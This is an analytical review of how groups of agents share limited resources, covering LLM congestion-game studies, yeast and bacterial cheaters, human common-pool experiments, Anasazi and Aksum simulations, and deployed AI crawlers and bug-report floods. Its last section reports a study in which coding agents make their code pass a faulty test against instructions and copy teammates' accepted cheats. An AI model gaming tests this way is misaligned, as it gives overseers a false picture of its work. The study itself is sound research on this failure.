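The mix of models may affect how well agents share a limited supply, even if no model takes food from another. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested this with N = 7 agents that repeatedly decide whether to use a resource, which overloads if more than C of them try at once. Agents that try gain a point if there is no overload and lose one if there is. The scores are reversed for agents that hold back.

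The models are tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and include GPT-2. They do not reason about what to do. Each reads a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. A program that knows C then adds up the model's probabilities for every number from 0 to C. This sum, q, is the model's estimate of the chance that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition, p, from 0 (always go against the forecast) to 1 (always follow it), and tries to use the resource with probability

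pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If a model's estimated chance of room is 30 percent, a pure follower tries 30 percent of the time and a pure contrarian tries 70 percent of the time.

Johnson compared five kinds of group: agents that flip biased coins independently, identical models whose dispositions adapt through learning, different models that do not learn, different models that learn, and different models that learn and also form groups with similar agents. When C/N was below about 0.5, the coin flippers caused the fewest overloads and the identical learners the most. Above 0.5, the different models that learned caused the fewest, with almost none. Johnson concludes that model diversity and learning increase overload when resources are scarce and reduce it when they are abundant.

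This conclusion depends heavily on the coin flippers. Johnson built them to try with probability C/N, so their average demand equals the capacity. The other agents never learn C or N. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes the effect of diversity with the effect of knowing the capacity.

The dispositions may explain much of the rest. They start evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so their average is 0.5. If all the models made the same forecast, the average agent would try with probability 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 at any capacity. The table compares the chance of overload when seven independent agents each try with probability C/N to the chance when each tries with probability 0.5.

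| Capacity C | C/N | Overload if agents try at rate C/N | Overload if agents flip fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 onwards, so they reproduce the switch near 0.5 without language models, diversity or learning. At a capacity of 1, they overload the resource 94 percent of the time, close to the 91.5 percent that Johnson reports for the most sophisticated agents. Those agents may therefore do badly under scarcity mainly because about half of them try to use the resource in each round, however little of it there is.

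The same habit makes the group-forming agents look good under abundance, because the overload rate does not count unused capacity. When five or six agents could have used the resource, only three or four tried on average. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a related failure, in which agents do not take full advantage of a resource that has grown.

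The fairest test of diversity compares identical learners with learners that use different models, because neither group knows the resource's capacity. When the resource was scarce, the identical learners overloaded it more often than the mixed group did. If seven identical agents move together, demand can jump from 0 to 7. Different models tended to split into opposing groups, typically two groups of three and one agent on its own, so some held back while others tried to use the resource.

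Agents do not die in this game, and the winners might not survive if they needed the resource to live. With a capacity of 1, followers that formed groups won 84.2 percent of the time. But the resource was overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, and agents won those rounds by holding back. Using the resource can therefore account for at most 8.5 percentage points of the followers' win rate, so most of their wins came from going without it.

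Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give the cars identical, cheap software. The results support this advice only if the software has the correct numbers of cars and stations, and if the cars make their random choices independently.

### Larger models in the same game

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested models in groups of three or four agents sharing a resource with a capacity of one or two. They told the agents both numbers, so ignorance of the capacity cannot explain the results. Larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, compared with 53.8 percent for smaller models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. If each agent had instead decided at random whether to use the resource, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number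 of agents, overloads would have occurred in 26 percent of rounds with three agents and a capacity of one, and 31 percent with four agents and a capacity of two.

Those coin flips are a demanding standard, because the agents had instructions to maximize their own scores, not to prevent overload. Suppose three agents share a capacity of one, and each tries with probability p. An agent that tries wins with probability (1 − p)², since both others must hold back, and an agent that holds back wins with probability p², since both others must try. These chances are equal when p is 0.5. At that point no agent can gain by changing only its own behavior, and the resource is overloaded half the time. A similar calculation for four agents and a capacity of two gives an overload rate of about 57 percent.

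The smaller models therefore did about as badly as rational, selfish players would, while the larger ones did worse. Mori and Johnson blame the agents' similar reasoning. If every agent sees that the resource was empty last round and concludes that now is a good time to try, they all arrive at once. But the 43 runs did not keep all other conditions equal between large and small models, so size may not be the cause.

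Results from newer models weaken the case that greater ability leads to worse outcomes. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested models playing against copies of themselves and compared their results with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat this benchmark in nearly all games, while most of the open-weight models fell below it in games about avoiding congestion. Larger open-weight models did not consistently do better or worse than smaller ones.

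Results also depend on whether agents act simultaneously or take turns. In *DPBench* (2026), agents compete for the same resources and can reach a deadlock. When they all acted at once, deadlock occurred in 25 percent of runs with GPT-5.2, 55 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13 percent for agents that acted at random. Taking turns prevented agents from all grabbing resources at once, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then never reached a deadlock. Claude Opus 4.5 still did so in 60 percent of runs because its agents waited too long for each other.

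Similarity can also be an advantage. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family coordinated better in games where they could not talk. Similar models are probably better at settling on a common rule, such as a catch limit that all five fishers would think of independently. They may be worse at spreading out, for example if each fisher had to choose a different spot on the lake.

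## Comparisons with microbes, human groups and past societies

A simulation can show that a mechanism could wipe out a population, but not that this happens in real populations. Experiments with microbes are the most direct check, because a researcher can start a population with a known share of cheats, starve it and count the survivors a few days later. Human groups and past societies are closer to what many modelers want to explain, but the evidence from them is harder to interpret.

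### Yeast that shares its sugar

Budding yeast can live on sucrose if it makes invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into simpler sugars. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* explains that this happens near the cell wall, so a cell captures only about 1 percent of the sugar it produces and the rest diffuses away to other cells. Making invertase takes energy, and a cell that makes none can live on the sugar its neighbors produce.

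Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, mixed ordinary yeast with a cheating strain that lacked the invertase gene. Every day they diluted each culture 667-fold into fresh medium, so a population had to grow 667-fold between dilutions to maintain its size. Without cheats, a culture either settled at a stable size or died out, depending on how many cells it started with. The critical level was therefore a size of the yeast population itself, as in the population models of Hauert and colleagues.

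They then followed 60 mixed cultures for five days, or about 50 generations. Cooperators became more common when cells were sparse, because each kept a little of its own sugar, while cheats became more common when cells were crowded and sugar was plentiful. Dense cultures spiraled towards a balance in which only 8.6 percent of cells were cooperators. Cultures that were too sparse died out even as their share of cooperators rose.

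In the chemostat model of Schuster and colleagues, cheats grow faster than cooperators at every density, so both types die out. In yeast, by contrast, cooperators keep 1 percent of the sugar they produce, which is enough for them to outgrow cheats when cells are few.

The cheats did little visible damage under normal conditions. Mixed cultures settled at about 57,800 cells per microliter, compared with 59,600 for cooperators alone. But when Sanchez and Gore diluted the cultures 32,000-fold on a single day, all six cooperator populations recovered and all six mixed ones died out. Tests at ten dilution strengths showed that mixed populations could withstand a shock only about a fifth as strong as cooperators alone could.

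The number of cells that could make invertase may explain this. A 32,000-fold dilution left roughly 370 cells in a 200-microliter cooperator culture and 360 in a mixed one, but only about 31 of those 360 could make invertase.

Mixed populations also survived more often when the change was gradual. Only one of six survived when the daily dilution jumped from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, but all six survived when the cultures first spent ten days at 1,333-fold. Cooperator populations survived both the sudden and the gradual change.

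These extinctions count as failures of cooperation because populations of nearly the same size survived the same shock when they had no cheats. The cheats would not have driven these populations extinct without the shock, and population size before the shock barely indicated the risk.

### Bacteria whose cheats die first

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that cooperates when it starves. Tens of thousands of cells exchange chemical signals and gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into hardy spores. The others die or remain ordinary cells.

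In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) tested this system under repeated starvation. According to *MyxoEE-2*, a summary of the experiment, they used three strains that cannot make the necessary signals. Alone, these strains form few or no spores, but among cooperators they form more than their share. Each strain began as 1 percent of a well-mixed population, which then went through five cycles of growth in rich broth and five days of starvation.

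Some cheats coexisted with cooperators for many generations. Others could spread until the population crashed and then die out, while the cooperators survived. Unlike evolutionary suicide, this self-inflicted extinction did not eliminate the whole population. The chemostat proof treats populations as continuous quantities, so it does not allow for this outcome. After a severe crash, chance may leave no cheats among the few surviving spores, or the cheats may have too few cooperators left to exploit.

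In one lineage, a cheat mutated into a new cooperator, which the researchers named Phoenix. It displaced the original cooperators, and its cheating parent strain could not exploit it. Models with two fixed types leave out this route to recovery.

Whole populations also go extinct in the laboratory. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that *Myxococcus* cheats have repeatedly caused large crashes and, in some cases, extinction. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, however, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) found that a collapse caused by cheats can help to rescue cooperation. Their engineered bacteria needed a shared compound to survive an otherwise lethal stress, and the rescue depended on spatial constraints and on how essential the compound was.

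Cheating can thus destroy a microbial population, but the presence of cheats is a poor predictor of extinction unless one also knows how much cooperators keep for themselves, how harsh the environment is and how quickly it changes.

### People sharing a market

Researchers can't starve human volunteers, so experiments with people measure overuse instead of death. Deadman, Schlager and Gimblett (2000), in *Simulating Common Pool Resource Management Experiments with Adaptive Agents Employing Alternate Communication Routines*, describe a well-known series by Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker. Eight players each receive 10 or 25 tokens a round. A token in a safe market earns 5 cents. If the group puts X tokens into a shared market, that market pays out

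23X − 0.25X²

cents in total, which the players divide in proportion to their tokens. The group earns most when X is 36, while players who each respond selfishly to the others end up at 64.

If each of the eight players has put 5 tokens into the shared market, moving one more token there from the safe market earns its owner an extra 6.5 cents but costs the other seven players a total of 8.75 cents. The fishers face the same dilemma, except that the shared market resets every round and cannot run out.

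The experimenters measured how much more each group earned from the shared market than the same tokens would have earned in the safe one, and scored this gain as a percentage of the highest possible gain. Selfish equilibrium play scores 39 percent. Groups whose members could not talk scored 37 percent with 10 tokens and −3 percent with 25, so with 25 tokens they earned slightly less than if they had used only the safe market.

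Talking raised scores a great deal, even though players still chose in private. After one ten-minute discussion, groups averaged 74 percent over the next five rounds, and then their earnings declined. Groups that could talk after every round scored between 97 and 100 percent.

Deadman and colleagues built eight simulated agents to see whether simple rules could produce the same results. Each agent had up to 16 rules, some taken from interviews with the human players. One rule was to invest more in whichever market had paid better per token, and another was to copy the group's average. Agents tracked how well each rule would have done and periodically switched to the best. Without communication, they averaged about 43 percent with 10 tokens and −10 percent with 25, close to the human figures.

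In both cases, the adaptive agents' agreement is far closer than random choice would produce. Players who picked a number of tokens at random, with every number equally likely, would average about 93 percent with 10 tokens and −251 percent with 25.

The agreement weakened once the agents could communicate. In one version, they told each other their most profitable investments, and each adopted whichever looked best for itself. These groups took 100 to 250 rounds to settle, with scores from 39 to 98 percent. In the other version, a central program recommended the investment that would be best if everyone made it. Most agents complied at first, but within a few rounds one or more had usually switched to something more profitable.

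The second pattern resembles the behaviour of people after a single discussion, but neither version resembles that of people who talked after every round and kept to the best plan. As Deadman and colleagues stress, their agents exchanged numbers rather than holding conversations, so the comparison is not exact. Still, rules that reproduced the behaviour of silent groups were not enough to predict how regular discussion would help them.

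### A valley in Arizona

Past societies provide examples of real population decline, which laboratory groups cannot. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) introduced Artificial Anasazi, the best-known simulation of such a society. The Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, farmed maize in a valley in northeastern Arizona until about 1300. Researchers use tree rings, pollen and river sediments to estimate how much maize the land could have produced each year, and excavations to estimate the number of households.

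The Artificial Anasazi simulation runs from 800 to 1350. According to *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* (2009), each simulated household has five members, needs 800 kilograms of maize a year and can store maize for up to two years. The simulated number of households follows the main features of the archaeological record, including much of the rise and fall.

Janssen rebuilt and analyzed the model in that 2009 paper and found that its fit depends on two parameters that adjust the valley's carrying capacity, the number of households it can feed. Assuming that the population equaled the carrying capacity every year already produces a fairly good fit, and the agents' behavior improves it only modestly. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the simulation captured how the Anasazi behaved.

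In an invented example, a harvest of 160,000 kilograms feeds 200 households, and a drought that halves it leaves enough for 100. The population will then fall under almost any rule that makes households multiply when well fed and disappear when hungry, so most of the shape of the population curve comes from the harvest data.

An adjustable carrying capacity can also hide a failure of cooperation. Suppose the valley could have fed 200 households but only 140 survived because families with a surplus did not share it. A modeler who left out sharing and reduced every harvest by 30 percent would get the right number of households for the wrong reason. Both explanations fit the household count, but the first implies that neighbors could have saved the other 60 households, while the second implies that nobody could have.

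Critics have called Artificial Anasazi only one candidate explanation of the population's history. *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior of the Ancestral Pueblo* builds on this criticism by searching for other rules by which households might have chosen their farmland. Such a search can show how many explanations fit the household count, but deciding between them requires other evidence, such as where people farmed or stored food.

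### Three equations for Aksum

The same problem arises in a simulation that explicitly models cooperation in the kingdom of Aksum, in what is now northern Ethiopia and Eritrea. *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons* (Vasellini, Cecconi and Vilone, 2026) revisits a model that Vasellini and others published in 2025. The model extends Sugarscape with a map of the region's soils and rivers and 698 early settlement sites. Agents near a site play a public goods game in which cooperators donate 10 percent of their sugar and defectors donate nothing. If the donations are large enough, the surrounding land temporarily becomes more fertile.

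The researchers ran the simulation 100 times with the game and 100 times without it. The population peaked at about 3,200 agents with the game and about 2,400 without it, then settled at around 2,100 either way. More generous donations or slower loss of fertility raised the peak but hardly changed the final population.

Vasellini and colleagues then reproduced this pattern with three equations, without fitting any parameter to the simulation. Let A be the number of cooperators, B the number of defectors, N their sum and K the carrying capacity, with the land's natural capacity set to 1. From one generation to the next,

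A → r_A A(1 − N/K)

B → r_B B(1 − N/K)

K → K − 0.0015, plus 0.00483 if at least half the population cooperates

A negative population counts as zero, and K never falls below 1. Cooperators grow slightly more slowly (r_A = 2.860) than defectors (r_B = 2.995).

Crowding slows both types equally, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by about 4.5 percent per generation, however the land's capacity changes. The ratio starts at about 63 to 1 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 90 generations. By then the capacity has risen to about 1.3. It then starts to fall, returning to 1 after another 200 generations. Eventually only defectors remain, and their population settles at 1 − 1/r_B, or about two thirds of the natural capacity. That formula does not include the cooperation bonus, so cooperation cannot affect the final level.

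This improves our understanding because it shows that some twenty interacting rules are not needed to produce the pattern. But the two models reach the same final level in different ways. Cooperators vanish in the equations, whereas about 40 percent of agents in the simulation are still cooperators at the end, because strategies mutate and agents lose nothing by cooperating away from the sites.

The simulation's own success rule offers a further reason for the decline. A game with n players who hold R units of sugar between them succeeds if donations reach 0.05n + 0.05R. If every player holds s units, the share of cooperators must be at least

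0.5(1 + 1/s).

For a game to succeed, 55 percent of players have to cooperate when each has 10 units, and 62.5 percent when each has 4. As the land fills up and agents get poorer, games can therefore start to fail even if nobody changes strategy. The equations instead use a fixed threshold of 50 percent.

Their formula can also produce an extinction that has little to do with cooperation. If the starting population N exceeds the carrying capacity K, 1 − N/K is negative and the formula sets both types to zero at once. Vasellini and colleagues point out that another standard formula for crowding avoids this artifact because it never gives negative populations.

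None of this establishes why the real Aksum declined, because the equations match a simulation rather than a historical population curve. An archaeologist proposed in 1981 that environmental damage contributed to the decline, but later argued that social factors usually matter more in historical collapses. Charcoal from the region shows no abrupt environmental change in the Aksumite period. Another explanation is political fragmentation and the loss of Red Sea trade.

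Vasellini and colleagues suggest evidence that might help test the environmental explanation. If it is right, the land's response to cooperation should determine how high the boom rose but not how long it lasted. They also deduce from the equations that a lasting boom needs some institution, such as punishment of free-riders, that makes cooperators grow at least as fast as defectors. They have not yet modeled how such an institution would arise.

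### Language models in place of people

Language-model agents might represent people better than rule-based agents do, because they learned from human writing. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested this against a large experiment in which people repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors in a network. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and players earned nothing otherwise. The researchers had language models play the same game, but called the choices "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognize it.

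In the first test, nine open-weight models cooperated at very different rates on a grid of 625 players, and Llama 4 came closest to the human average. The table compares Llama 4 with people on that grid and on an irregular network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbors. In half the conditions, the links changed every round. The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

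| Network | People, average | People, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed links | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Irregular, fixed links | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, changing links | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Irregular, changing links | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

Llama 4 reproduced the general pattern of the experiment, in which cooperation fell early and then leveled off. Some of this agreement is due to selection, because the researchers had picked the model that best matched the group average. Its averages were still off by 4 to 9 percentage points.

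The individual results were further off, because some people cooperated far more than others while the copies of Llama 4 mostly behaved alike. In at least two of the four conditions, simulated players who cooperated randomly at the average human rate came closer to the human distribution than Llama 4 did. However, these players, like Johnson's coin flippers, were given the right average in advance.

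The agents also responded to their neighbors differently than people did. People became steadily more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbors did. Llama 4 often reacted more sharply, and on the fixed grid, after a defection, it became less likely to cooperate as more of its neighbors cooperated. For agents on that grid that had just cooperated, the predicted chance of cooperating again was typically off by almost 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced this error to about 26 points.

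These differences matter because two populations can have the same average cooperation rate and still react to a change in opposite ways. For example, every agent in one hypothetical population might cooperate 40 percent of the time, whatever the others do. In another, each agent might cooperate with a probability equal to the share of cooperators in the previous round, which also starts at 40 percent. If permanent defectors replace a quarter of the agents in each population, cooperation drops to 30 percent in both. It stays there in the first population, but in the second it keeps falling by a quarter of its value every round and is below 2 percent after ten more rounds.

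A simulation can therefore be good enough to forecast an average under familiar conditions but useless for predicting the effect of a greedy newcomer or a new rule. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues similarly distinguish reproducing an outcome from explaining it.

*Same Method, Different Task* looked at whether populations of language models contain the same mix of types as human groups. Its 540 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. In groups of four, they drew materials from a common store for eight periods. Some agents only read about their payoffs. Others had a reserve of 50 units and an operating cost of 20 per period, and the program removed them if the reserve ran out. To last all eight periods, agents with a reserve had to take an average of 13.75 units per period and could take up to 36.

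After the game, each remaining agent stated how much it would take if the others withdrew each of ten amounts. Among agents with nothing at stake, 92 percent of those running on Claude, 95 percent on Nova and all of those on Llama were the same cooperative type, which takes less when others take more. The study found no free-riders in any condition, compared with about 30 percent of people in the human experiment it uses for comparison.

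Giving agents a reserve to protect changed the mix of behavioral types only for Nova, where the cooperative type fell to 51 percent. Another 27 percent of Nova agents took more when others did, and the rest fitted no type. Insolvency rates were between 22 and 32 percent, depending on the model, and small shortfalls caused some of the insolvencies. Claude agents took 13.4 units on average, just under what they needed. Nova agents withdrew more as their reserves shrank, but often too late.

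The comparison with people is weaker than it looks from these percentages. The human players could gain by free-riding, but the simulated agents had nobody to free-ride on because one agent's withdrawals never affected another. The most restrained agents had also become insolvent before they could answer the final questions, so the reserve condition's results exclude them.

The agents' stated intentions also did not reliably predict their actions. Claude agents with nothing at stake almost all described themselves as cooperative, yet in the last period they took 17.7 units more than their mid-game average. Agents with a reserve to protect increased their take by only 6 units. *Same Method, Different Task* proposes repeating the experiment with a store that agents can really exhaust, and giving some agents different backgrounds and preferences. If free-riders then appeared only among the agents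 with varied backgrounds, the earlier uniformity probably came from giving every agent the same prompt.

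## What carries over to deployed AI agents

The mathematical and reinforcement-learning studies model both the agents and their world, so their results apply to a real system only as far as it meets the same assumptions. The language-model studies put real language models in a simplified world. GovSim, for example, tests GPT-4o, which companies have also built into products, so the results are direct evidence of how that model responds to a written description of a lake. It is unclear whether a budget or a request quota is similar enough to the lake for the model to behave the same way.

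### How deployment differs from a simulated lake

Deployed agents share computing power, bandwidth, money and the attention of people who read their output. They also share request quotas, which limit how many requests a service accepts in a given time. The table shows how each feature of deployment probably affects two kinds of collapse. These effects are inferences from the mechanisms in the simulations, not measurements.

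| Feature of deployment | Collapse of the resource | Extinction of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas, bandwidth and computing power are back in full a moment after use | Less likely | Less likely |
| Money does not grow back by itself | More likely | More likely |
| People can burn out and quit | More likely | Little effect |
| Operators can restart agents that stop | More likely | Less likely |
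| Operators can add servers or money | Less likely | Less likely |
| Outsiders can set and enforce rules | Less likely | Depends on the rule |
| Agents can switch to another service | More likely | Less likely |
| Harm falls on people instead of agents | More likely | Little effect |

A quota of 100 requests a minute resets every minute, however much the agents used before. Overuse can deplete human attention, though, as it can a fish stock. People recover overnight from one busy day, but a volunteer who quits after months of overload may never return, and those who stay have more to read.

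Death also works differently for deployed agents. An agent stops when someone shuts it down, when its budget runs out, or when a company withdraws the product. Operators can easily reverse the first two by starting another copy. Deaths in a simulation reduce demand on the scarce resource, but an operator who restarts every failed agent keeps demand high. Withdrawing a product stops all of its agents at once, but the company may do so for reasons unrelated to scarcity, in which case restraint among the agents would not have prevented the shutdown.

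Operators of deployed agents can increase the supply of a scarce resource, for example by adding servers, which nobody in GovSim can do. They can also impose limits without a vote by the agents, which would have helped Rehm's fishers. Both remedies depend on the operator noticing the problem in time, and limiting heavy users also requires knowing who they are.

The last two rows of the table are about incentives. Each fisher at the lake bore a share of the damage it did. An agent that can move to another service bears less, and a crawler (a program that automatically downloads web pages) loses almost nothing when it slows a site for human readers. Agents that leave a service they have overused reduce the load on it, but they take their demand elsewhere.

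### A shared quota with automatic retries

Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a minute, and ten agents each send it nine new requests a minute. The service can answer all 90. If it rejects a request, the agent automatically sends it again the next minute. In this example, rejecting a request uses half as much capacity as answering one, so when D requests arrive in a minute and D is between 100 and 200, the service can answer only 200 − D of them.

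In one minute, an agent sends 15 extra requests. Of the 105 that arrive, the service answers 95 and rejects 10. In the next minute, those 10 and the 90 new ones make exactly 100, and the jam is over. With 25 extra requests, it never ends:

| Minute | Requests arriving | Answered | Rejected and sent again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 85 | 30 |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 130 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
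| 5 | 190 | 10 | 180 |
| 6 | 270 | 0 | 270 |

The dividing line is a backlog of 20 requests. In general, the backlog grows without limit once it exceeds

(capacity − new requests per minute) / cost of a rejection,

where answering one request costs 1. Here that is (100 − 90)/0.5 = 20. The quota itself refills every minute, but the retries give the system a critical level much like the pasture's.

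After the first minute, no agent needs more than its fair share. The agents could still avoid the failure by spreading the 30 rejected requests over the next three minutes. The service would then receive 100 requests in each of those minutes and answer them all.

An impatient agent can gain by doing the opposite. In the third minute, a request has a 54 percent chance of being answered. If one agent sends each of its 13 requests twice, 143 requests arrive and the service answers 57. That agent's chance of getting at least one copy answered rises to about 64 percent, while the other agents' chance falls to 40 percent.

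The operator can end the jam at any time by deleting the backlog. Adding capacity also works, but the amount needed grows quickly, from just above 120 at the start of the fourth minute to 140 a minute later. If the agents had only enough money to run for ten minutes without an answer, all ten would stop, and the service would be ready for new requests as soon as they did. The whole population would be extinct while the resource remained intact, but the operator could undo this by restarting the agents with more money.

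*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes a general problem in which agents each push a system by less than some limit but together exceed it. Beyond that point, further effort works against the agents' own goals. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this problem.

### Crawlers and agents on Wikimedia's servers

The best-documented cases of overuse come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media grew by 50 percent from January 2024 to early 2025. Most of the growth came from programs that collect images for AI models.

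Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, and the foundation keeps copies of those in data centers near the readers. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from a central data center. By these figures, a page view by a bot caused about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as one by a person.

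Crawlers also use up spare capacity. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. A few of the foundation's internet connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues say the foundation can normally handle such peaks, but the steady load from bots had left less room for this one. In the quota formula, too, a smaller burst is enough to cause trouble when there is less spare capacity.

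The crawlers were only partly responsible for this load. A Wikipedia editor pointed out in a comment on the article that the foundation had offered no bulk download of its media files for more than a decade, so even a considerate company had to fetch them one by one. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that is available in bulk. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that many open-source software projects were also struggling with aggressive AI crawlers.

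Most crawlers are simple programs that gather data for AI companies and do not reason about a shared resource. A later case may involve language-model agents. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found agents operated by OpenAI had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The foundation thinks the agents may have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026.

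The outage affected the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search a free database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that it lasted almost 95 hours. At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old.

Engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation recorded one such failure in *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026). Scrapers overloaded the database, which began rejecting requests to protect itself. It also rejected updates from the foundation's own software, so its data became stale. The stale data triggered a second safeguard, which slowed requests to the main Wikidata site.

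Finding the cause took four days because the engineers based their first limits on a sample of one request in 128, which missed one of the scrapers. A program that sends only 200 very demanding queries has about a 21 percent chance of not appearing in such a sample at all. The first limits also blocked some legitimate users.

The rate of timeouts returned to normal when the engineers finally blocked that one scraper, which is unusually good evidence that the overload was avoidable. However, the foundation's review attributes the outage to scrapers without naming OpenAI, and nobody has shown that this scraper was one of OpenAI's agents. The service was also fragile, because it runs on database software that its developers abandoned in 2018.

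The source of a heavy load is not always obvious. During an earlier overload, the engineers' usual tools showed no blatantly abusive traffic, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025). Under Wikidata's rule for such periods, editing bots should slow down when the data is more than ten minutes old. Like the grazers that stop eating when the grass is low, bots that obey this rule can be exploited by bots that ignore it.

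None of these cases is a resource collapse in the strict sense, because the services recovered. The harm fell on readers, volunteers, staff and donors, and there is no sign that any agent stopped running as a result.

### Reports that use up maintainers' time

Open-source software depends on maintainers, often volunteers, who review problems that outsiders report. Their time is a common-pool resource, because anyone can send a report and each one leaves less time for the rest. AI has made reports very easy to write.

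The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. During 2025, they received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. According to the news site LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. The project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026.

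The false reports became rare, but the workload kept growing. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) described reports that were both more numerous and better. By May, more than one was arriving each day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026).

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, with better ones taking longer. If the average report took eight hours, one a day would take 56 hours a week, more than a full-time job. Some of this work is wasted on duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code.

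Ending the payments removed a reward for using up the maintainers' time, yet they soon had more reports to read than before. This result is informative, but AI tools were improving during the same months, so nobody knows how many reports would have arrived if the payments had continued.

Accurate reports also make it harder to say what cooperation would require. A report of a real flaw can protect curl's users, whereas an extra fish benefits only the fisher. The reporter could save the maintainers' time by checking for duplicates and including a fix, which few do. The maintainers can't simply ignore the reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argues that ignoring real flaws would leave users vulnerable, and adds that some of the developers have contracts to provide secure software.

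The problem extends beyond curl. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which the largest projects were hit hardest and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. Burnout is a warning sign for a resource that depends on people staying, but these findings don't show how many have left.

Filtering can move the work of checking AI bug reports from maintainers back to those who generate them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in 20 reached a maintainer. This protects maintainers' attention as a catch limit protects fish, provided that others can't bypass the filter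 and write to the maintainers directly.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Restraint may also depend on whether agents see others break rules without consequences. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, or about 12,400 if an agent that worked through several rounds counts only once. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test.

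Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7 percent of them cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Once that record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid considers two reasons why agents might copy an accepted cheat: they may take its acceptance as permission, or the cheat may show them a method that works. Only permission would matter much at a lake, because every fisher there already knows how to take more fish. To isolate the effect of permission, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only the label. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. Permission therefore explains part of the copying, but the remaining 68 percent suggests that the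 method mattered too.

Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the record had already marked it as accepted.

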